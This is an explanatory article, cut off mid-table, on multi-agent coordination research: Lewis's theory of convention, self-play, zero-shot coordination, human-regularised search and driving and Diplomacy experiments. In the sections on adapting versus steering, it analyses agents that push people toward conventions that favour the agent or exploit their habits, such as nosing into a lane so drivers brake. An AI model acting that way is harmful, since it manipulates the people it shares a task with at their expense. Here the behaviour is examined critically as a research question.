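# AI agents that adapt to human conventions instead of steering people

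## What a convention is, and what adapting to one means

People who share a road, a kitchen or a card table coordinate by convention. They settle on one of several workable ways of doing things, and each person keeps to it because the others do. An artificial agent that joins them, such as a self-driving car or a card-playing program, can learn the group's convention and follow it, or it can act in ways that move people toward a different one. Researchers in game theory, machine learning and robotics have built both kinds of agent, which can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A car that waits at a junction and a car that edges forward to make others wait may rely on the same forecast of what other drivers will do.

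### The driving game

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road with no markings. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide and each gets 0.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver 1 keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

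A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two, both drivers on the left and both on the right, leaving aside a third in which each driver tosses a coin. The payoffs favour neither side, so a driver cannot work out which to pick from the table alone and has to know what the other driver will do.

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built a general account on problems of this kind, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is still arguably the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. In plainer words, a regularity in how a population behaves, in a situation that keeps coming up, is a convention if:

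1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. whenever all but one follow it, everyone wants the last person to follow it too;
5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would have wanted to see followed on the same terms.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Condition 4 requires more than a Nash equilibrium does, because a driver who keeps right must also want the oncoming driver to keep right. Condition 5 makes conventions arbitrary. Sweden, for example, drove on the left until 1967, and that worked too. In Lewis's view, fines for driving on the wrong side change little, since a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would do so whatever the police did.

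A convention can be arbitrary and still be worse than an alternative. Lewis borrows Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag if they all take part, or rabbits if each goes alone. The stag would feed them better, but if they always split up and catch rabbits, Lewis counts that as a convention, because nobody gains by hunting stag alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller disagrees because a rabbit hunter has no reason to care whether the others hunt rabbits too, so condition 4 fails. Whether or not such habits count as conventions, groups can get stuck in ones that serve them badly, and an agent that adapts to such a group gets the same poor results.

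Other critics, including Margaret Gilbert, object that Lewis's definition leaves out people's sense that they should follow conventions. For example, people think a guest ought to send a thank-you note even where few guests still do. Lewis answers that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against what others expect and prefer, and they respond with reproach or distrust. An agent that ignores a convention may therefore fail to coordinate with people, and they may also treat it worse afterwards.

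If p is the probability that the other driver keeps right, then keeping right has an expected value of p and keeping left has an expected value of 1 − p, so right is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5. The required probability is higher when a failure to coordinate loses much more than success gains. In one of Lewis's examples, a risky action gains 3 if the partner plays along and loses 26 if the partner does not, while a safer action gives 0 and 1 in the same two cases. If p is now the probability that the partner plays along, the risky action is worth taking only if 3p − 26(1 − p) is greater than 1 − p, which requires p above 0.9.

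Such confidence can come from an agreement or from precedent. Lewis imagines having driven all around the United States and seen many cars on the right and none on the left. He may then infer that nearly everyone there drives on the right, and that the stranger coming toward him has inferred the same from seeing other cars. People without a precedent can still use a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out. Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

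Researchers who study artificial agents usually keep only the core of this definition. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game and drop the conditions about common knowledge. They call two conventions incompatible if a team is no longer in equilibrium when one player follows the first convention and everyone else follows the second. Driving on the left and driving on the right are incompatible in this sense.

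### Policies and partners

A policy is a rule for what an agent or person does in each situation, possibly with probabilities. Because players often see only part of the game, a "situation" here means everything a player has observed and done so far. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) write a policy as π(a | τ), the probability of action a after the history τ. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. J(A, H) is the total reward that an agent with policy A and a person with policy H can expect to earn together, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The best response to H is the policy A that maximizes J(A, H).

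Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself as partners. It searches for the pair of policies (π¹, π²) with the highest J(π¹, π²), so training chooses both partners' policies. In the driving game, self-play easily reaches a perfect score by settling on either left or right.

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. For two-player games, the definition that Chirra and colleagues use amounts to taking two separately trained teams, π and ρ, and averaging the scores of the two mixed teams:

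½ [ J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²) ]

Suppose each self-play run in the driving game settles on a side at random. Every run then scores 1 with itself, but the average cross-play score is 0.5 because half of the pairings collide. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that training in a simulator can likewise produce real cars that never hit each other but drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. A popular variant of the test, inter-seed cross-play, pairs runs of one algorithm that differ only in their random starting numbers. Chirra and colleagues regard a high score on it as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. An algorithm whose own runs cannot work together is unlikely to work with anyone else, but runs that do work together may share a convention that people don't use.

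Two research problems with easily confused names deal with unfamiliar partners. One is ad hoc teamwork, which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set out in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with many types of teammate without being able to plan with them beforehand, and the designer controls only that agent. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define the field in nearly the same way in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*.

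*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which several designers separately build agents that will meet once. The designers cannot agree on policies, so the problem is to find a learning method they should all adopt. Hu and colleagues name two differences from ad hoc teamwork. A zero-shot agent arrives with a finished policy and has no time to revise it, whereas an ad hoc agent typically learns about its teammates while playing with them. A zero-shot agent also needs to do well only with partners whose designers were preparing for strangers too, while an ad hoc agent may face anyone. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) expresses the second difference by describing zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, with a single teammate known to have computed an optimal solution.

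On that strict reading, a person fits poorly as a zero-shot partner, because no training algorithm produced the person's habits. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore classify play with humans as ad hoc teamwork in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Chirra and colleagues use "zero-shot" more loosely and count people among the agent's unseen partners. This looser sense, coordinating with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter without joint training, is more useful when the partners are human. It also allows the agent to adjust during play, as long as its policy was ready before the partner appeared.

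### Why a partner's mistake can help or hurt

Self-play need not produce good teammates, even though it has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using two small game trees. In both, the agent moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right.

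The first tree is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The agent assumes the person will make the reply that is worst for the agent. It goes right, expecting the person to go left and leave it with 3, which is more than it would get against a competent opponent on the other branch. The person mistakenly goes right instead, and the agent gets 7.

In the second tree both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left, expecting the person to choose the reply that earns them both 8. The person again makes a mistake by going left, so both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

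In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal agent can compute in advance the minimum score it will get, and a weaker opponent can only raise that score. In a common-payoff game, the score that a self-play agent reaches with its own copy is the maximum, if training has found the best joint policy. No other partner can raise it, and a partner who departs from the plan may lower it a lot. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so a player can take their part from any of them without doing worse. This isn't true of common-payoff games such as driving, where two drivers will crash if one follows "both keep left" and the other follows "both keep right".

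A partner who competently follows a different convention disrupts the agent's plan just as much as one who makes a mistake. Mixed teams of humans and self-play agents that have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag seem to be counterexamples, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that those teams may have succeeded mostly through the agents' individual skill, with little coordination. They then tested the idea in a simulated kitchen that is hard to run without coordination.

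### Adapting and steering in symbols

An adapting agent estimates the person's policy H, treats it as given, and looks for the best response:

choose A to maximise J(A, H), with H held fixed.

A steering agent takes into account that the person will change in response to the agent. If R(A) is the policy that the person comes to follow when the agent follows A, the problem becomes:

choose A to maximise J(A, R(A)).

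One of Lewis's meeting problems shows how an agent that adapts and one that steers can choose differently. Two people want to meet and can go to any of three places. Meeting is worth 1.5 to each of them at P1, 1.2 at P2 and 1 at P3. If one of them is an agent and the other is a person who always goes to P3, the agent's best response is to go to P3 and get 1, because it would get only 0.5 alone at P1 and 0.2 alone at P2. If the person will instead eventually go wherever the agent keeps going, a steering agent goes to P1 and waits. It gets 1.5 once the person joins it there, but whether it gains overall depends on how many meetings the two missed in the meantime.

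The person also gains in this example, so steering looks harmless. In another version of the problem, the agent and the person have different preferences. P1 is worth 1.5 to the agent and 1 to the person, while P3 is worth 1 to the agent and 1.5 to the person. An agent that steers still chooses P1, which now leaves the person worse off. The case for steering therefore depends heavily on whether the reward in J is really shared, and designers usually have to specify that reward themselves.

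Carroll and colleagues' agents adapt in the sense of the first formula. During training, the program that stands in for the person is part of the environment, and the agent works around its choices as it would the cooking time of a soup. But a fixed H can still include reactions to what the agent does. The stand-ins for human players that Dizdarević and colleagues built do not learn during a test, yet they respond to what their partner has done earlier in the game. If H includes braking whenever a car noses into the lane, the best response to H may well be to nose in. Holding H fixed removes the agent's reason to change people's habits but not its reason to exploit the habits they already have, so the two formulas are harder to separate in practice than on paper.

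So a model of people can serve either aim. The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what people did in recorded situations. A designer can train an agent against this model, or use it as a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person in tests. Human-aware planning, which covers any planning that uses a model of what people will do, want or expect, can also serve either aim. If a planner predicts that a pedestrian will step back from an approaching car, it can slow the car so that she doesn't have to, or keep the car at the same speed and let her step back. Models that also predict how people adjust to an agent over time supply the R in the second formula, and make deliberate steering possible.

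Research on ad hoc teamwork also covers both aims. In *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (2013), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues study an agent that knows more about the environment than its teammate and tries to influence the teammate's behaviour so that the pair gets the best joint payoff.

### Two test games: Overcooked and Hanabi

Many experiments on coordination use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, built by Carroll and colleagues. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. At each timestep a cook moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. The aim is to serve as many soups as possible, within 400 timesteps in Carroll and colleagues' tests. The difficulty comes from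 the floor plan. In some kitchens the cooks get in each other's way, in one neither can serve a soup alone, and in another it is quicker to pass onions across a counter than to carry them round. In one scene from the paper, a soup is ready, a second pot still needs an onion, and the person is standing near the dishes. The most efficient plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup. An agent that assumes an optimal partner expects the person to do this, so it goes for a dish, but the person has probably already set off for one too.

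Bard and colleagues describe the rules of Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each in games of two or three players, and four in larger games. They try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. Playing a card that does not fit loses the team one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0. Otherwise the team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

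A two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game, far too few to identify the colour and rank of every card that matters, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. Human beginners soon assume that a partner who points out a card wants them to play it. Carroll and colleagues mention trained agents with a different convention, in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Either convention works if both players use it, but a person who meets the agents' convention for the first time has no way to guess it.

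## Learning a group's convention from a small sample of its behaviour

Cars trained only by self-play could end up driving on either side of the road, but a brief look at real traffic would show which side people use. Several training methods therefore use self-play to learn how to drive, and a small record of human behaviour to determine which of the possible conventions the cars adopt.

### Finding the equilibrium that fits the data

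Lerer and Peysakhovich consider an agent that can practise in a simulator for as long as it needs, but knows the group it will join only through a small data set. Each record pairs a situation with the action that one member of the group took there. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group already follows some equilibrium, and the agent has to find a best response to it.

A small D says little about most situations, so a huge number of policies agree with it. Far fewer of these are equilibria. In the driving game, one sighting of a car on the right is enough, because only one of the two conventions agrees with it. The exact problem is:

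choose π to maximise Σ log πᵢ(a | s) over the records in D, where every player's πᵢ must be a best response to the policies of the others.

The sum measures how probable the recorded actions are under π, and the condition excludes any π that is not an equilibrium. A designer could list and score every equilibrium in a small game but not in a large one, so Lerer and Peysakhovich look for a training procedure that is likely to reach the right equilibrium.

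Making every policy agree with D throughout training can create equilibria that the real game does not have. In the paper's example, five players each choose A or B and get a point for every other player who chose the same. The real equilibria are all-A and all-B. If the training holds one player at A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four would gain by switching.

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore first study a method that uses the data only at the start. In best-response dynamics, two players take turns replacing their policy with a best response to the other's current one. The starting policies determine where this process ends, and those that lead to an equilibrium E make up E's basin of attraction. The method draws a random starting policy, overwrites it with the recorded action wherever D has one, and then runs the dynamics as usual.

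Their theorem covers games in which the dynamics always converge and which have a property called Markov strategic complements. One policy is closer to E than another if, wherever the two differ, the first does what E prescribes. A game has the property if moving one player's policy closer to E never moves the other player's best response further away. Roughly, the more consistently one driver keeps right, the more reason the other has to keep right. In such games, data from E never shrink E's basin, and data from at least one situation enlarge it.

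The proof has two steps. First, take a starting policy that already leads to E. Overwriting it with data from E moves it closer to E, so the partner's best response is at least as close to E as it would have been without the data, as is every later response. When the original sequence reaches E, the altered one must therefore have reached it too. Second, take a policy that does not lead to E and change it to match E one situation at a time. Once every situation matches, the policy is E, so one of the changes must have made it lead to E. The policy just before that change does not lead to E, but overwriting it with a data set that includes the decisive situation makes it do so.

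The theorem guarantees only a better chance of reaching the group's convention, and only when its condition holds. The condition can fail when a partly adopted convention gives worse results than no convention, because a partner's best response may then be to move away from it.

### Traffic, a code and a stag hunt

Overwriting a few entries works for a policy stored as a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each situation, and it can generalise from a few examples only after it has learned something about the game. The practical method, observationally augmented self-play, therefore keeps the data in use during training. Each player i minimises

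L_PG − λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where L_PG is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as expected reward rises, the sum runs over the records of player i's actions, and λ sets the weight of imitation. A constant λ could bring back false equilibria like the one in the five-player game. Letting λ fade to zero would remove that risk, but Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it at 1 in their experiments, and the agents still fitted in with their partners.

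In the traffic experiment, 10 agents drive around a grid and see only the position of their own goal and the agents nearby. An agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall. Across 20 runs, self-play settled on two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained newcomers with a few observations of one group and placed each newcomer among nine agents from that group. With twenty observations, two for each driver, the newcomer picked the correct side and earned almost as much as an agent trained with the group. Imitation alone failed with the same data, because an agent can learn which side to use from twenty observations but not how to reach goals and avoid collisions.

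In the language experiment, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols. A code needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, and agents from separate self-play runs did poorly together. A fairly small number of observations fixed this for both roles. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, whose whole policy is a table with three entries. Even with hundreds of observations, it failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn to move.

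The third experiment is a version of the Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. Stepping on a plant earns an agent 1 point. Stepping on the stag earns each agent 5 points if both do it at the same time, and nothing otherwise. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together. Early in training the partner rarely turns up at the stag, so agents learn to gather plants before they can learn joint hunting. To get hunters for the test, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents under altered rewards, with nothing for plants and 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone. A new agent, trained under the original rewards with a moderate number of observations of these hunters, often learned to hunt. It then earned more than agents trained together by self-play, while imitation alone was again not enough.

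So data from the group can help training choose between equally good conventions, and can also lead it to one that self-play would almost never reach. *ConventionPlay* (2026) shows the same bias in a simple matrix game where some conventions are harder to discover than others. A population of self-play agents was heavily skewed toward the easy conventions, and only a few policies followed the hardest. Running self-play many times in the hope that one run matches the group's convention is therefore a poor substitute for observing the group.

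In all three of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the group consisted of trained agents that had already converged. Their behaviour was far more regular than human behaviour would be.

### Penalising departures from human play

A second family of methods starts with behaviour cloning. The cloned policy, called the anchor and written τ, gives a probability for every action in every situation, including situations the records do not cover. The agent then trains or plans to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the anchor. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planning method of this kind, now known as piKL.

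Suppose that action a has value Q(a), the reward the agent can expect from it given what the others do. The agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(π‖τ), which is zero when the agent plays exactly like the anchor and grows as the two separate. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the calculation uses a multiplier μ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

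Q(a) − λ[log π(a) − log τ(a) + 1] − μ = 0.

Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant, gives the piKL rule:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and the actions are worth 1 and 2. With λ = 1 the weights are 0.9e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, so the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.77. With λ = 0.2 that probability falls to 0.06. The two actions are equally likely when λ = 1/log 9 ≈ 0.46. More generally, when people favour one action over another by nine to one, the agent chooses the less common action more often if it is worth at least about 2.2λ more. The agent never takes an action that people never take, however valuable it is, because τ(a) = 0 for that action.

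In a game, Q(a) depends on what the other players do, and they may be following the same rule. Jacob and colleagues therefore simulate many rounds of choices before each move. After every round, each player updates the average value that each of their actions would have earned against the others' choices so far, and applies a slightly softened version of the rule. Jacob and colleagues prove that if the players learn at a suitable rate, the divergence between a player's average policy and the anchor ends up no greater than a constant divided by λ.

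The driving game shows how the penalty can select a convention. If everyone keeps right with probability x, then keeping right is worth x and keeping left is worth 1 − x, and the rule gives a new probability x′:

x′ / (1 − x′) = [τ / (1 − τ)] exp((2x − 1)/λ),

where τ is the anchor's probability of keeping right. Let τ be 0.9, and let training begin with everyone on the left. With λ = 0.2, x rises to 0.06, then to 0.10, and within about ten rounds almost everyone keeps right. With λ = 0.1, x rises only to 0.0004 and stays there. A penalty that is too weak leaves the wrong convention stable, even with an anchor that points clearly to the right one.

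Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested how precisely an anchor selects an equilibrium in small two-player zero-sum games. ("Steering" here refers to the training process, not to people.) Each game had a continuous range of equally good equilibria, described by a number such as the probability of bluffing. When Leal started the anchor at a chosen equilibrium, self-play ended 0.007 away from it on average, and a control showed that the result followed the anchor rather than the initial policy. The method was less reliable near the edge of the range in one game, where a target of 0.32 produced 0.186. A fixed anchor that was not an equilibrium also left the agent with weaknesses that a good opponent could exploit. This is a concern for anchors cloned from people, who rarely play an exact equilibrium.

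### Reversing the divergence

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, brought the idea to simulated driving. They added a penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained agents by self-play to minimise

(1 − λ) L_PPO + λ D(τ‖π), where D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) log[τ(a) / π(a)].

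D(τ‖π) reverses the direction of the KL divergence in piKL. It weights each action by how often people take it, whereas piKL weights it by how often the agent does. D(τ‖π) becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to something people do, so the agent must give every such action some probability. The agent can also adopt an action that people never take, because doing so increases the divergence only by taking probability away from other actions. Under piKL, the agent can almost completely drop an action that people take but cannot add one that they never take.

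The example with human probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 2 illustrates the difference. The first figure in each cell is the probability of the usual human action. Both columns come from maximising expected value minus λ times the divergence.

| λ | Penalty D(π‖τ), as in piKL | Penalty D(τ‖π), as in human-regularised PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.68, 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.82 |
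| 0.01 | almost 0, almost 1 | 0.009, 0.991 |

As λ shrinks, the probability of the usual human action falls exponentially fast under piKL but only in proportion to λ under the reversed penalty. The slower decline is useful if the action belongs to a convention whose value the reward leaves out, and harmful if the action is a mistake. The choice of penalty may matter less in practice, since Jacob and colleagues did not find its exact form critical. They also point out that the standard tree search used in chess and Go implicitly has the reversed penalty.

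The reversed penalty is also close to Lerer and Peysakhovich's imitation term. D(τ‖π) equals −Σ τ(a) log π(a) plus a constant, so minimising it means imitating the clone. Unlike their term, the penalty takes the actions to imitate from the clone, so it applies in the situations the agent reaches in self-play, not only in the recorded ones. Dizdarević and colleagues used the same loss to train their stand-ins for human Hanabi players. The anchor can also be a policy written from a text description of a convention.

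### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's move. Only one player can win outright, but winning is very hard without cooperating with other players. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

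Jacob and colleagues measured how often their agents correctly predicted people's orders in 226 recorded games, and how well the agents scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty predicted people much less accurately. One of them, DORA, learned from self-play alone and predicted 29.1% of orders.

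In chess and Go, regularised search predicted people's moves slightly better than imitation alone, and it could win more than 85% of its games against the imitation models. In Diplomacy, piKL had not clearly improved on imitation's predictions. A chess model trained on players rated around 1900 matched their moves 53.2% of the time on its own and 54.3% with regularised search. Most of the settings that the researchers tried improved both prediction and playing strength. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that also plans can resemble them more closely than one that only imitates.

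Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added self-play training and tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, on people. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, which they interpret as types of player. The higher a player's λ, the more closely it sticks to human habits instead of mostly pursuing reward. When Diplodocus plans a move, it assumes every player's λ is drawn from this range, but it chooses its own move with a low λ. It therefore expects the others to play much like people and comes close to a best response to them.

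Sixty-two people took part in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six anonymous people, so seven equally good players would each average a score of about 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different λ values. BRBot learned an approximate best response to the cloned policy.

| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
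|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that, with these margins, the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly separate it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much wider. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

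One comparison agent began with networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. Its play became less human as training went on. This limits what one can conclude from Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem, in which the data affect only the starting point. In a game this large, the human data had to influence training throughout.

Diplomacy is also a competitive game, and Diplodocus learned human conventions to outscore the people who follow them. High scores show that an agent understands the group's conventions, but they don't show that the other players are better off playing with it.

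In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play Diplomacy by imitating a policy based on the piKL rule. A player may command up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, so the model chooses orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. It beat Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent, in no-press play, using an estimated 1.5% as much training data. The opponents in these tests were other programs, so the result is evidence of playing strength more than of fit with people.

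### Driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned their anchor from 30 minutes of driving in 200 short traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and no other reward. No rule required them to keep a safe distance or stay in lane, so any such behaviour had to come from the anchor or emerge in self-play.

When the agents controlled every car in the training scenes, about 93% of cars reached their goals with or without the penalty. In 10,000 new scenes, where one agent drove among replays of recorded human drivers, plain self-play agents reached their goals 67.4% of the time and collided 27.3% of the time, while agents trained with the penalty reached their goals 76.3% of the time and collided 14.7% of the time. The clone alone collided 14.4% of the time, but it reached its goals only 44.0% of the time and often left the road. Among replayed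 drivers in the training scenes, plain self-play agents collided in 40–65% of cases when their routes crossed other cars' routes, while agents trained with the penalty did only slightly worse than when they drove with copies of themselves. The agents trained with the penalty also kept more distance from other cars and drove more like the recorded drivers.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large model trained to predict traffic, and applied the penalty in piKL's direction. On a benchmark that compares simulated with recorded traffic, its agents scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.716 for human-regularised PPO and 0.710 for plain self-play. Because *SPACeR* changed both the anchor and the direction of the penalty, the comparison cannot show which change helped. The anchor's quality seems not to have been decisive, since agents trained with a small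 anchor that scored only 0.64 still scored about 0.73.

Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for choosing actions that were likely under the anchor. Adding this to the goal reward gave a score of 0.69, slightly below the goal reward alone, while adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. The KL penalty, D(π‖τ), contains the same likelihood term plus a reward for variety. Without the reward for variety, an agent does best by always making the most common human choice, whereas drivers in real traffic make a range of choices.

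In the most recent of these driving studies, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined how much human data the method needs. They returned to the penalty D(τ‖π) and trained agents on 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of driving. They also added penalties to the reward for collisions and for leaving the road. They compared the agents with SMART, a leading imitation model, by counting the collisions each caused when driving among replayed human drivers.

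| Human driving data | Self-play with an anchor | Imitation (SMART) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 30 minutes of data, as expected if agents learn the skill through self-play and need the data only to learn the convention. The remaining collisions were also milder. Plain self-play agents had a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the collisions they caused, compared with 2.0% for agents with an anchor. However, the anchor raised the share of cars leaving the road from 0.6% to between 1.1% and 1.4%.

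Much of the progress since 2024 did not come from human data. Plain self-play's collision rate, counting collisions of every kind, fell from 27.3% to 2.7%, although the two studies differ in simulator, reward and choice of test car. In the 200 hardest scenes, agents with an anchor still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

The replayed drivers in these tests cannot react. If the agent pulls out in front of a replayed car, the car drives into it, where a person might have braked. The tests therefore penalise an agent that relies on others to give way, which helps distinguish agents that adapt from agents that push in. But they cannot show how an agent would treat people who do give way, or how people would change their driving around it. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents among simple cars that follow a formula to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but these cars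 have no conventions to learn. The researchers leave open how far their results carry over to real roads.

### Is there a stable convention worth joining?

All these methods assume that the records reflect one settled convention and that the agent should adopt it. Real groups can violate these assumptions in several ways.

A group may follow more than one convention. The Hanabi games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected all come from a community with a well-known set of written conventions, but players combine different parts of the set and adapt them within a single game. A clone that cannot distinguish these styles averages them. If half the records came from a country that drives on the left and half from one that drives on the right, the anchor would give each side a probability of 0.5, and the penalty would not help the agent choose. Bakhtin and colleagues' mixture of player types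 does not solve this, because the types differ only in how closely they follow the same anchor.

People also do not behave exactly as an equilibrium requires. Lerer and Peysakhovich's exact problem rules out any policy that contains a mistake, even one the group makes every day. The penalty methods are less strict, and reward can correct errors in the anchor. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the actions inferred from human recordings, cars left the road more than 12% of the time, but agents trained with the resulting anchor did so 2–4% of the time in the training scenes.

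However, the reward penalizes courtesies as well as mistakes, because both take time. In the 2026 study, plain self-play agents finished their trips in 38 steps on average, while agents with an anchor took 64, partly because they yielded at junctions and did not cut in. If λ is too low, training removes these courtesies along with the errors, and if it is too high, the agent also copies the errors. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether the penalty can make up for everything that a simple reward leaves out.

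Conventions also change. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies piKL to Hanabi, keeps the same cloned anchor throughout to stop the final policy drifting from human conventions, but a fixed anchor does not help when people change those conventions. An agent anchored to Swedish traffic from before the 1967 switch to driving on the right would have kept driving on the left, and a higher λ would have held it more closely to the old convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that an agent could keep adjusting its policy after it joins the group, but they did not test this.

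Finally, a stable convention can be a bad one. The Stag Hunt experiment ended well because the data came from hunters. With data from gatherers, the same method would have made gathering more likely, since the imitation term favours whatever the group does, however little it earns. The piKL agent can depart from a human habit when the gain is large enough, but it calculates that gain from what it expects the others to do. Among people who all gather plants, an agent that hunts the stag alone earns nothing, so no value of λ makes it favour hunting.

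## Training an agent against a model of human play

An agent can also use human data only to predict its partner, without being pushed to act like a human itself. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to earn as many points as possible with that model as its partner.

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group has settled on an equilibrium, and they look for a policy that belongs to it. Carroll and colleagues instead allow for people whose mistakes keep them from playing any equilibrium. They train their agent as a best response to the clone, which need not be a best response to the agent.

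Suppose drivers in the driving game keep right 80% of the time and lapse at random. An agent that copies them exactly passes safely with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The best response is to keep right every time, which passes safely with probability 0.8. But the best response depends heavily on the estimate. If poor data led the designer to estimate that drivers keep right 45% of the time, the agent would always keep left and pass safely only 20% of the time.

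### From recorded games to a trained agent

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded their play in five kitchens. They discarded games that ended early and pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left about 18,000 timesteps of play per kitchen.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Recorded games | Play of two clones together |
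|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | 16 | Mostly close to average human play |
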